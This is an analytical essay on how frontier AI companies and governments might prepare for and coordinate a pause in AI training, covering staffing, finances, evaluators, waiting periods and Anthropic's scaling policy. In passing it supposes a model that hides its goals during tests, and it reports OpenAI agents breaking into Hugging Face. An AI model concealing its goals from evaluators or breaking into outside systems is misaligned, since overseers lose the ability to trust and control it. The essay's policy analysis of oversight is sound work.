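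One solution is to let the research continue but keep its results out of the next model until somebody has reviewed them. Anthropic has a similar rule for its training methods. According to Mathur, before using a significant algorithmic advance in training, it assesses whether the advance is safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting model. During a pause, a company could apply the same check to any exempt project that might improve capabilities. A named person would rule on doubtful cases within a day, so that researchers didn't wait long to learn whether they could proceed.

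### Why staff might resist

The operational part of the plan sets out what each employee does after the stop. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a 2023 forum post, explains why leaders who neglect this may decide never to pause. Its author admits to knowing almost nothing about how AI companies govern themselves and assumes they have basically no plans for a pause. A commenter replied that Anthropic had already promised in its safety framework to plan for one.

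The people who train frontier models have the most to lose from a pause, which would take away their main project and may leave them without a role. They also tend to have high status and long tenure, which helps them rally their colleagues. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, its employees threatened to leave together, and the post says a backlash of that size wouldn't be surprising if a company paused overnight.

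Rivals still training models would be glad to hire these people, who would bring their knowledge of the paused company's methods. Leaders who expect this have a strong reason not to pause. If they pause anyway, they lose staff to companies less willing to stop. The departures could also increase the danger by helping more companies reach the capability level that made the first one pause, and any of those companies might fail to stop there.

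The post suggests that a company could warn employees early, perhaps through an internal prediction market where they bet on whether a pause will happen within a certain time. The company could keep a restructuring plan up to date so that fewer people are left with nothing to do, and offer unhappy employees paid leave, for several years if necessary. The author also wants a culture that honours small sacrifices for safety, and commitments between companies so that those that pause don't lose their staff to the others.

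Paid leave may be the weakest of these. One commenter points out that fewer than a few thousand people have ever been able to experiment on very large clusters, so paying them to stay away would deprive rivals of scarce talent for a while. But tens of thousands of others would want to learn the same skills, and AI could eventually do much of the work. Replacements matter less in a pause of a few weeks or months, since newcomers need time to learn. Sending capable engineers home would still be wasteful when the company is short of people to secure its systems.

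### Pause roles

Another commenter proposes giving every employee a "pause role" alongside their normal job, meaning a research project or team that they expect to join if the company pauses. A pretraining engineer might know a year ahead that she will help secure the computing clusters. She would already have met the person leading that work and obtained the access she needs. The company could also match researchers with projects on its safety agenda.

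Keeping these roles current takes little time. Suppose 100 people each spend half a day every three months training for their pause role. That takes 200 working days, or 40 person-weeks, a year. If the training saves each of them two weeks at the start of a pause, it saves 200 person-weeks per pause. The training then saves more time than it takes if the company pauses more than once in five years, or more than once in two and a half years if only half the roles turn out to be useful. These numbers are illustrative, but both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work more than once in 2026.

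Commenters disagreed about how hard the move would be. One thought that large companies rarely change many employees' work within days or weeks. Another replied that software companies reorganise all the time and sometimes move large parts of their staff at once. On this view, the people who keep servers running or prepare data don't need to care much what their work is used for. Only a fairly small number of researchers would have to change direction, and good ones probably have safety ideas they haven't had time to pursue.

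The reply seems right about the infrastructure staff but optimistic about the researchers, who would also need test cases, data and computing time. A third commenter adds that the existing safety effort has to be big enough to take them in. An effort that already uses a large share of the company's people and resources can absorb the rest gradually, but newcomers will overwhelm a tiny one. That commenter was impressed by OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power for safety, which the company later honoured poorly, if at all.

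The person who suggested pause roles accepted that the right work depends on what caused the pause. That is a good reason not to give everyone a single detailed assignment. An infrastructure engineer can prepare to tighten access and search records, since both will be needed after almost any incident. A researcher might have two roles, one for evidence of misalignment and one for a dangerous capability, and the head of safety would choose between them when the pause begins.

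### What happened when Anthropic moved people

Anthropic has tried reorganising twice. It moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026, and it reorganised again for the November delay.

These moves support the view that software companies can reorganise and still function, but they were small. thezvi gives Anthropic's headcount at the end of September as about 5,300, so 150 people would be less than 3% of it. The people who moved were also product engineers, who were not the concern of the 2023 post. They had jobs to return to, and the company kept training frontier models while they were away.

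The November move is a better test because it took people from RL training and pretraining, including some senior leaders. Many of them were still changing jobs at the end of that month, so it is too early to judge whether they will stay. Anthropic lists the possible loss of key staff as a risk to investors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, though many companies do the same.

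Employees seem to have become more willing to accept a slowdown since 2023. Nolan reports that more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow frontier development if needed. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist were among them. A company that paused after such a letter would probably face less of a revolt than the 2023 post warned of.

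But the signatories were asking for something that would also bind their rivals. An engineer can support that and still object if her own project stops while a competitor's continues. The letter is also weak evidence of what non-signatories think. A few dozen of them could do a lot of damage by leaving if they were the people who knew how to run the largest training jobs.

### Paying the bills

A company like Anthropic is unlikely to run out of cash during a short pause. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. thezvi also reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the following quarter and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies costs of about $15 billion a quarter, or $5 billion a month. Even with no revenue, the company could have covered those costs for about 26 months.

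This estimate is generous, because adjusted accounts usually leave out some expenses and Anthropic's computing bills are rising quickly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that payments to one supplier, SpaceXAI, will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. But if total costs doubled to $10 billion a month, the money would still last 13 months, even without money from the stock market listing.

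Most customers would also keep paying, since a company can delay its next model and go on selling the current ones. Anthropic paused some of its RL training in the summer of 2026, and thezvi thinks it struggled against its rivals that quarter for other reasons too. Its revenue still grew by 45% in three months.

A long pause could be financially ruinous for Anthropic. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company has agreements for $475 billion of data centre capacity over the next decade and can't cancel most of them. thezvi puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require payment "regardless of actual usage".

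Anthropic's income depends largely on how much customers use its models. The company has warned that slower-than-expected growth could leave it short of cash and at greater risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Two customers provide about a fifth of its revenue, so losing either could noticeably reduce it. If they moved to a rival's newer model after a year, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips that had served them.

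The contributor who proposed the plan to pause suggests that AI companies build up income that doesn't depend on more dangerous models. A company could sell very cheap, weak models, or narrow systems for uses where mistakes do little harm. It could also sell safety tools to other AI companies. This income would continue during a pause, so the company would need less persuading to stop.

These businesses probably could not replace $5 billion a month. Prices for older models tend to fall as competitors release better ones, and a rival may not want to buy its safety tools from the company it is trying to beat. The idea works better if everybody pauses. The contributor also argues that if all the companies could support themselves by selling early versions of very capable AI cheaply, none would be under such pressure to build superintelligence.

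Even in a six-week pause, a finance director will be tempted to rent idle chips to customers to cover fixed costs, which is another reason to reserve some chips for safety work before the pause starts.

### Shares and the stock market

Money affects employees more directly through their shares. If a company pays people partly with a claim on future profits, a pause destroys part of their pay. One commenter on the 2023 post considered this an extremely important omission from the list of remedies, and proposed paying employees mainly in money that keeps its value. Another suggested buying back shares that employees already own.

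Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 in salary and $700,000 in shares a year, and a long pause halves the share price. Her pay falls from $1 million to $650,000, and a rival can easily offer her the missing $350,000. Her own company could also make up the difference. Doing so for 200 key people would cost $70 million a year, less than half a day's spending for a company that spends $5 billion a month. Doing so for all 5,300 employees would cost about $1.9 billion a year, or about 11 days' spending.

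A promise to top up annual pay in this way would be cheap insurance, but it wouldn't solve the whole problem. An employee who joined early may own shares worth many times her salary, and no company could afford to guarantee the value of all its employees' shares.

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 makes it easier for employees to turn some of their wealth into cash before any pause, because they can sell shares on the open market once the usual post-listing restrictions end. The company therefore has less need to buy the shares back. But on the day a pause begins, everyone will be able to see investors' reaction in the share price.

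The forum contributor wanted investors to know that a long pause might be necessary, and to accept the risk. Anthropic's prospectus partly meets this request. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company warned in the prospectus that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, so people who bought shares in November had fair warning.

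Investors who have been warned about short delays haven't necessarily agreed to a long stop. thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, and reads the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI. On this reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds. A serious limit on AI-assisted research would therefore restrict what shareholders are paying for. David Hsu of the Wharton School, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says the company is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

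In the first public test of the market's reaction, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning that the delay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches. This doesn't show that investors like pauses, because a major index was adding the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy them, and the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A longer pause could go much worse, since a halt with no end date would give investors far more reason to sell than the six-week delay did. In the story *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]*, a longer pause freezes trading in the still-private company's shares, and analysts expect them to lose 50–70% of their value.

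The listing also complicates one of the remedies from 2023, an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause. Its forecasts would give thousands of employees information that could move the share price, so the company would probably have to restrict their trading or publish the forecasts. It may be simpler to keep pause roles always up to date, so that people are ready without learning whether a pause is likely soon. Very few people need to know about the decision before the company announces it, and the plan can name them.

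### Rehearsing with a 14-day wait

A company can find many of the gaps in its plan by practising a small pause. Anthropic has announced a rule that could serve as practice, although the rule's main aim is to slow the use of AI to improve AI. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research intended to make later ones more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company may still use the model for security and safety research if it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. The wait also gives human researchers time to study the model before they use it to help build its successor.

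Amodei calls this an experiment. He wants the law to impose a longer wait on every frontier developer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for significantly more capable models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. He aims to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without any human understanding or intervention.

Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of what each waiting period would do:

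| Waiting period | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The 14-day estimates assume that developers follow the rule the whole time AI is rapidly accelerating its own development. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. All these estimates are uncertain, but even the 14-day rule would delay dangerous capabilities by more than the two to three days he expects from the six-week delay in pretraining. He wants the legal waiting period to be longer than 90 days.

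A rule that imposes a wait on each new model delays the automation of AI research by only about the length of a single wait in total, probably because research continues during the waits. Staff keep using the previous model, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given them.

How much they lose depends on how often new models are released. Tech Trenches dates two Anthropic releases to 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart. If a model that advanced the frontier were released every 48 days, a 14-day wait would keep researchers on the older model for less than a third of the time. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the next model would be released before the last had been cleared for capabilities research, so the models used for that research would always be at least one generation old.

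Lifland also thinks the 14-day rule gives Anthropic good practice at this kind of pacing. To follow it, Anthropic has to identify which models the rule covers, block the forbidden uses and decide which projects are exempt. Researchers have to find other work or go back to an older model. At one new model every seven weeks, the company would do this about seven times a year. It could record how long each step took and fix whatever went wrong before the next wait.

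The practice will teach less if nobody checks whether people follow the rule. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work, and that its announcement includes no plan to log which jobs used the new model or to publish that log. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, could check the log. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that companies have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. But a list of jobs, with the reason for each exemption, should reveal much less than the code of a training run, so it seems reasonable to insist that evaluators see it. The forum contributor's plan goes further by letting outsiders audit what a company's chips are doing.

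Even a well-kept 14-day rule leaves much of a pause unpractised, because training continues, customers notice nothing and most employees stay in their normal jobs. A company could test some of the rest with a two-day exercise once or twice a year, in which the head of security stops one real training run without warning and 20 engineers report to their pause roles. If half of them spend the first day waiting for a password, the company loses 10 person-days but can fix the fault before a real pause. In a six-week pause with 100 people, the same fault would waste 50 person-days, at a time when every day also gives a rival a chance to catch up.

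## Governments and rival developers

A company can rehearse its own part of a pause, but it can't make its rivals pause too. To stop for longer than its lead over them, it needs those rivals or a government to act as well. If it waits until a six-week pause begins to start those conversations, they will probably still be going on when the pause ends.

### What a paused company needs from outside

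Suppose a developer finds that its newest model hides its goals during tests, suspects that a rival's model does the same, and calls the White House. The official who answers has to judge whether the finding is real and whether it justifies interfering with another company. An official who has never read a risk assessment will need help, and most of the people who can provide it work for the companies involved.

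The developer also needs a safe way to hand over its evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help attackers and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Somebody has to decide beforehand who may see this information and how much of it they may pass on to the rival. The American government may be starting with less access to American companies' models than China has. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing the models' weights.

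Competition law is another obstacle. Competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel restricting supply, even though each company may delay its own product independently. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, according to The Indian Express. By November, lawyers were publishing advice such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). The Justice Department can tell companies whether it would challenge a planned agreement, but only after they have drafted it.

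Each company also needs a way to check that the others have slowed down, as Anthropic pointed out in June. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards.

### An emergency meeting in Washington

An essay posted on an online forum in September 2026 describes what might happen if nobody has prepared for a pause. A president becomes convinced that AI far smarter than people could escape human control, and summons the chief executives of AI companies and his security advisers. Some of the executives tell him their companies have no good plan for slowing down, because competitors might undercut them.

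The author expects the following weeks to resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis more than a treaty negotiation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement. President Kennedy and about fifteen advisers had thirteen days to deal with the missiles in Cuba and were unsure what the Soviet Union intended.

The president in the essay would have a long list of questions:

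- How dangerous is it to carry on, and how many months would make a difference?
- How large is the American lead over China, and could Beijing be hiding a big data centre?
- What would researchers do with the extra time?
- What exactly would the companies promise, and who would check?
- What could the United States offer China, and what would it do if China refused?
- Who decides when the slowdown ends?

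A developer that has prepared for its own pause can help answer several of these questions. Its research agenda is one answer to the third, and its restart criteria are a draft answer to the last.

One plan begins with a two-to-four-week "scramble" to reach an interim deal, meant to gain about three months. American companies would sign a voluntary charter and check on one another, while the United States and China would restrict the largest data centres. The deal aims to stop short of AI that can improve itself without limits, so ordinary development could continue for a while. Only a few sites can run the biggest training jobs, and governments would watch them with the spies, satellites and inspectors they already trust. During those three months, a crash programme would develop better verification tools for a durable agreement.

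If a single company's discovery prompted a six-week pause, the rushed response would take up two to four of those weeks before any other developer had slowed down.

### Deciding what has to exist beforehand

The author estimates that fewer than 100 people work full-time on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, and wouldn't be surprised if a crisis multiplied that number by 100 or even 1,000. With 10,000 people, the field could do as many hours of work in four days as it now does in a year. The essay therefore proposes prioritizing work that must be ready before or during the rush to respond, and leaving the rest until more people have joined.

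Under this rule, researchers should put off work on chips with built-in controls and cryptographic proofs of what a training run did. They should instead develop inspection procedures, records of where advanced chips have gone, and ways to monitor data centres by satellite or by the heat they give off. Someone should also write the memo for the president's meeting. The author wants prizes to attract people from intelligence and arms control, who know about bargaining with hostile governments but mostly haven't worked on AI.

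The four-day comparison makes the rule look better than it is, because thousands of newcomers would have the same trouble getting started as engineers who join a safety team during a pause. New chips also take a long time to design and manufacture, however many people help. But the rule seems right about the first few weeks, when officials are unlikely to base a deal with China on a tool they have never used.

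Readers of the essay disagreed about how much there is to do. One liked the approach but struggled to think of more than a couple of weeks' work, such as listing the people who would need to talk to each other. That may be a fair estimate of the labour, but even a small task can take months if several companies and agencies have to agree to it. For example, an inspection procedure might be ten pages long, but getting a company's lawyers to agree to let outside inspectors into its data centres will take longer than writing it.

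Another reader thought the real difficulty was getting anybody powerful to call the meeting, and doubted that President Trump could be persuaded.

A third reader suggested checking a site's networking hardware. The chips in a pretraining run have to exchange data quickly, so a site without enough of this hardware can't carry one out. An inspector could look for the cables between the racks without learning anything about anyone's models. The reader admits that researchers could still improve their algorithms on the remaining equipment, and Anthropic's delay of one pretraining run has the same gap. But the reader thinks a ban checked this way would still buy time to develop better checks.

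One reader also defended research that won't be ready for the scramble, but put more value on tools that could be used soon afterwards, such as a robust prototype for verifying inference (the running of trained models). This seems a sensible amendment to the rule. If the interim deal lasts only three months, a tool that takes a year to develop will be nine months late unless someone has already started on it.

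### Asking for the option to slow down

Two months before that essay, employees of the frontier companies asked for some of the same preparations in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed. They want the US government to support international work on the tools and rules that would make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI research, but they aren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

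In his thezvi blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz counts 1,224 signatures on the letter. The signatories include Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and several of Amodei's co-founders at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. An early count put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz found SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, conspicuously missing.

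He thinks the letter attracted so many people because it separates preparing to intervene from intervening. Someone who considers a slowdown premature can still want the means to carry one out. That was roughly his position before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He opposed using the poor tools available to force companies to slow down, but wanted governments to prepare, because there would be no time once the need was obvious. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, and said that failing to plan for one would be negligent.

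Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers the letter too soft. He thinks the security measures and oversight it discusses would be useless against an AI that was rapidly improving itself.

MIRI had proposed something stronger in 2025. Its researchers want governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development on demand. Governments would need to know where the advanced chips are, gather them in data centres that inspectors can monitor, and have the legal power to shut down the work there. MIRI wants them to then use the switch for an international halt, but a government could build it without having decided to halt development.

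Parts of the switch may already exist. If the AI Futures Project is right that Washington could make American companies slow down with little setup, the slow part is tracking chips across borders and agreeing on inspections, which, like a company's isolated network, take a long time to put in place. The switch would also give governments great power over an entire industry, and some opponents of the July letter saw even laying the groundwork for a deal as tyranny. Strict rules on who may use the switch, and for how long, would reduce that danger, and they would also be easier to write before an emergency.

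### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the closest thing to a working check on whether a company has slowed down. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and on 15 October the company announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. This took 33 days even though Anthropic was willing and had already worked with METR for a year. If a company began the same process on the first day of a six-week pause and took as long, only nine days of the pause would remain when the evaluators arrived.

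CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

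There was some conflict over these terms. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

Funding independent evaluation is also a problem. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build it up, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the company itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI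 Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

Checking that a company has paused should be easier than judging whether a model is safe, because a list of jobs like the one suggested for the 14-day wait would give an evaluator most of the information needed. But the evaluator also needs permission to share the list's contents with the company's rivals and the government. The arrangement only works if every important rival also has evaluators, including any that don't want them.

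### Where governments stand

The White House prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In the accord, which they signed with President Trump in September, the companies promise internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the people doing the checking. Trump called the accord morally binding. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports from a later White House meeting that the companies promised to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

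These people could become useful contacts in an emergency, but none of the promises requires anyone to slow down. Trump says that nobody can slow or stop AI development, and he has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up.

In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on keeping the American lead in AI. Its heads are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The vice president and the treasury secretary are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A paused company would want a force with a different purpose but quite similar members, because the intelligence director can receive secret evidence and the FTC enforces competition law.

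Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September that AI needs safety measures. The American government then announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The channel could save a president days in an emergency, but it wouldn't let either country see whether the other's data centres had stopped training.

Democrats will take control of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Wiblin points out that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republican senators and up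 to 31 Republican representatives.

Wiblin still expects Congress to get some things done. It could pass popular measures, such as rules against the theft of model weights or protection for whistleblowers. It could also fund the agency likely to oversee AI through a budget bill that Trump would find hard to veto, and question company staff under oath about unpublished safety tests, which would help more officials understand the evidence before an emergency. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress, and Wiblin wants California to act as a stopgap.

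He doubts any of this will be enough. He thinks a law that really slows the race will probably require another shock at least as big as the Hugging Face break-in. Willingness to act might then be 10 or 100 times greater, but many of the legislators involved would know little about AI, and the public might simply want to punish the companies. He therefore wants people to draft good legislation now. This is the forum essay's argument applied to laws instead of inspections, and it is probably stronger here because a draft law takes so little effort to prepare.

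### The proposals of 30 November

On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, he also set out five principles for federal legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) both summarise them. Each would give a paused company something it now lacks:

| Principle | What the law would require | What a paused company would gain |
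|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release | Officials who have seen such evidence before |
| Testing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block training, internal use or release | A way to stop a rival's dangerous model |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Someone who can see whether rivals have slowed |
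| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones | A delay that rivals share |
| Pace tied to safeguards | Power to block training or use if capabilities pass set limits and safeguards haven't kept up | A restart rule that applies to everybody |

In its June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asked for governments to have the power to block the deployment of dangerous models. Amodei now wants that power to cover training and internal use as well.

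He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. He would also block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access from China to data centres. If that works, American companies will have a longer lead and more time to pause.

Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that the rules will have much force. He worries on thezvi that a reluctant company could meet a reporting requirement with a report that reveals little. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the waiting period is too short, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The same article quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive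 rules.

OpenAI published its own proposal later that day. The proposal calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and these limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. For the first, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

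perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in a test passage (strictly, words and parts of words), and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2.

This measure suits pretraining, which teaches a model to predict text, but it suits RL training less well, because RL can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text. Companies would also have to test their models on the same passages, and none could have trained on them. OpenAI has decided to publish its own figures over time, which at least gives rivals something to compare.

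In Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, OpenAI says it wants shared standards to avoid putting more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage". The company says its September pause hurt its competitive position. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI called on other developers to make the same commitment.

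In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested an agreed yearly limit on the growth of AI capabilities and an international authority to inspect the largest projects. Three and a half years later, developers are still discussing how to measure that growth, so the question may be hard to settle during a pause.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some people think these proposals are meant to protect the companies that make them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that he called a later plan for federal testing a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicts that models would wait in line for approval while China won.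 Hot Air also claims that many of the evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic and its founders.

Anthropic's June framework partly addresses the worry about small competitors. Its rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. This would exempt a start-up but not a well-funded challenger.

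Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI suspects Anthropic of the opposite fault. He likes Amodei's essay, but told his followers that the only federal bill the company has supported did none of what the essay describes. That bill, a draft that leaked in October, would have let the government block a model only if it threatened over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill already proposed in Congress and might have made a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft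 after the backlash.

The leaked draft supports Bullock's view better than Sacks's. A company trying to hold back its competitors would be unlikely to ask for a blocking power that the government could so rarely use. But weak rules can also benefit a large company, and two researchers at the AI Futures Project fear that Amodei's plan would let developers continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Bullock proposes a fair test, which is to write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

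### Two deadlines

Anthropic has set itself two deadlines for turning these ideas into detailed policy. By 15 December 2026, it aims to publish a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators, including who pays them, what they may see and how they stay independent. By 15 January 2027, it will publish either a framework for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one.

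Anthropic added both goals to its Frontier Safety Roadmap on 19 October, 103 days after it declared its previous policy goal complete on 8 July and promised a replacement. The evaluator goal was still open on 24 November, and Anthropic does not appear to have published the proposal by early December, about two weeks before the deadline. Amodei's principles address some of the same issues, but a principle that evaluators should have access doesn't determine who will pay them.

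Anthropic plans to restart pretraining in the same month as the second date. If it begins the run in the first half of January, it could be training its next frontier model before its policy on pace is due.

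## Anthropic's promise to plan for a pause and what replaced it

Anthropic's policy goals with target dates are part of a public roadmap it introduced in February 2026. It had earlier made a more direct promise, to "proactively plan for a pause in scaling", in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. Many other developers modelled their own safety frameworks on that policy. The promise is probably the clearest any frontier developer has made to prepare for a pause, but Anthropic has since dropped it.

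### The 2023 promise

Anthropic said it would manage its plans and finances so that it could stop training models, or hold back a finished model for an extended period, if necessary. It would use the time to put the missing security and other safeguards in place. Its partners would keep the models they already had, since those would have already passed their safety tests.

The clause covered money, customers and the purpose of the pause. It didn't specify a length, budget or deadline, or what the people who train models would do. The missing length matters most for financial planning, because a company preparing for a six-week pause needs some cash in reserve, while one preparing for a pause of years also needs contracts it can cancel. By late 2026, Anthropic's finances suited a short pause much better than a long one.

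An Anthropic employee cited this clause in reply to the 2023 forum post on employee incentives. The employee agreed that a pause was unlikely to go well unless somebody had planned what staff would do, and knew of no public statement about Anthropic's plans. But the employee said the company had "thought about and discussed" what it would do if it trained a dangerous model before its safeguards were ready. This is some evidence of preparation, although outsiders could not judge how far the discussions had got.

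The policy also set out when a pause would begin. Anthropic grouped its precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels for handling dangerous germs. It promised to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever it could build models but could not yet meet the safety level they required.

To keep a model from reaching the danger level between tests, Anthropic designed the tests to trigger while the model would still need six times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in efficiency) to get there. Staff would test again each time effective compute had grown fourfold. In the worst case, a model would fall just below the trigger and its effective compute would grow fourfold before the next tests. It would then still need 1.5 times (6/4) as much to reach the danger level.

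That margin was meant to keep training safe while staff ran the tests. In an October 2024 review, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and its methods couldn't confidently predict the buffer. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it responded by extending the interval from three months to six. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. But a company can't tell how long it has left to prepare if it doesn't know how far it is from its trigger.

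### Looser triggers and a wider exit

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A 2025 version still had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". Meanwhile, the conditions that could lead to a pause were getting weaker.

In 2023, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running would have triggered stricter safeguards automatically. From 2024 it triggered only more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that this level of ability was less dangerous than it had thought. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic also narrowed its required security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Each change may have been reasonable, but both made a pause less likely.

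Anthropic also made it easier to loosen its own restrictions. Williams and Freund trace this change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The 2023 version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed it if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous the situation was and press the American government to act.

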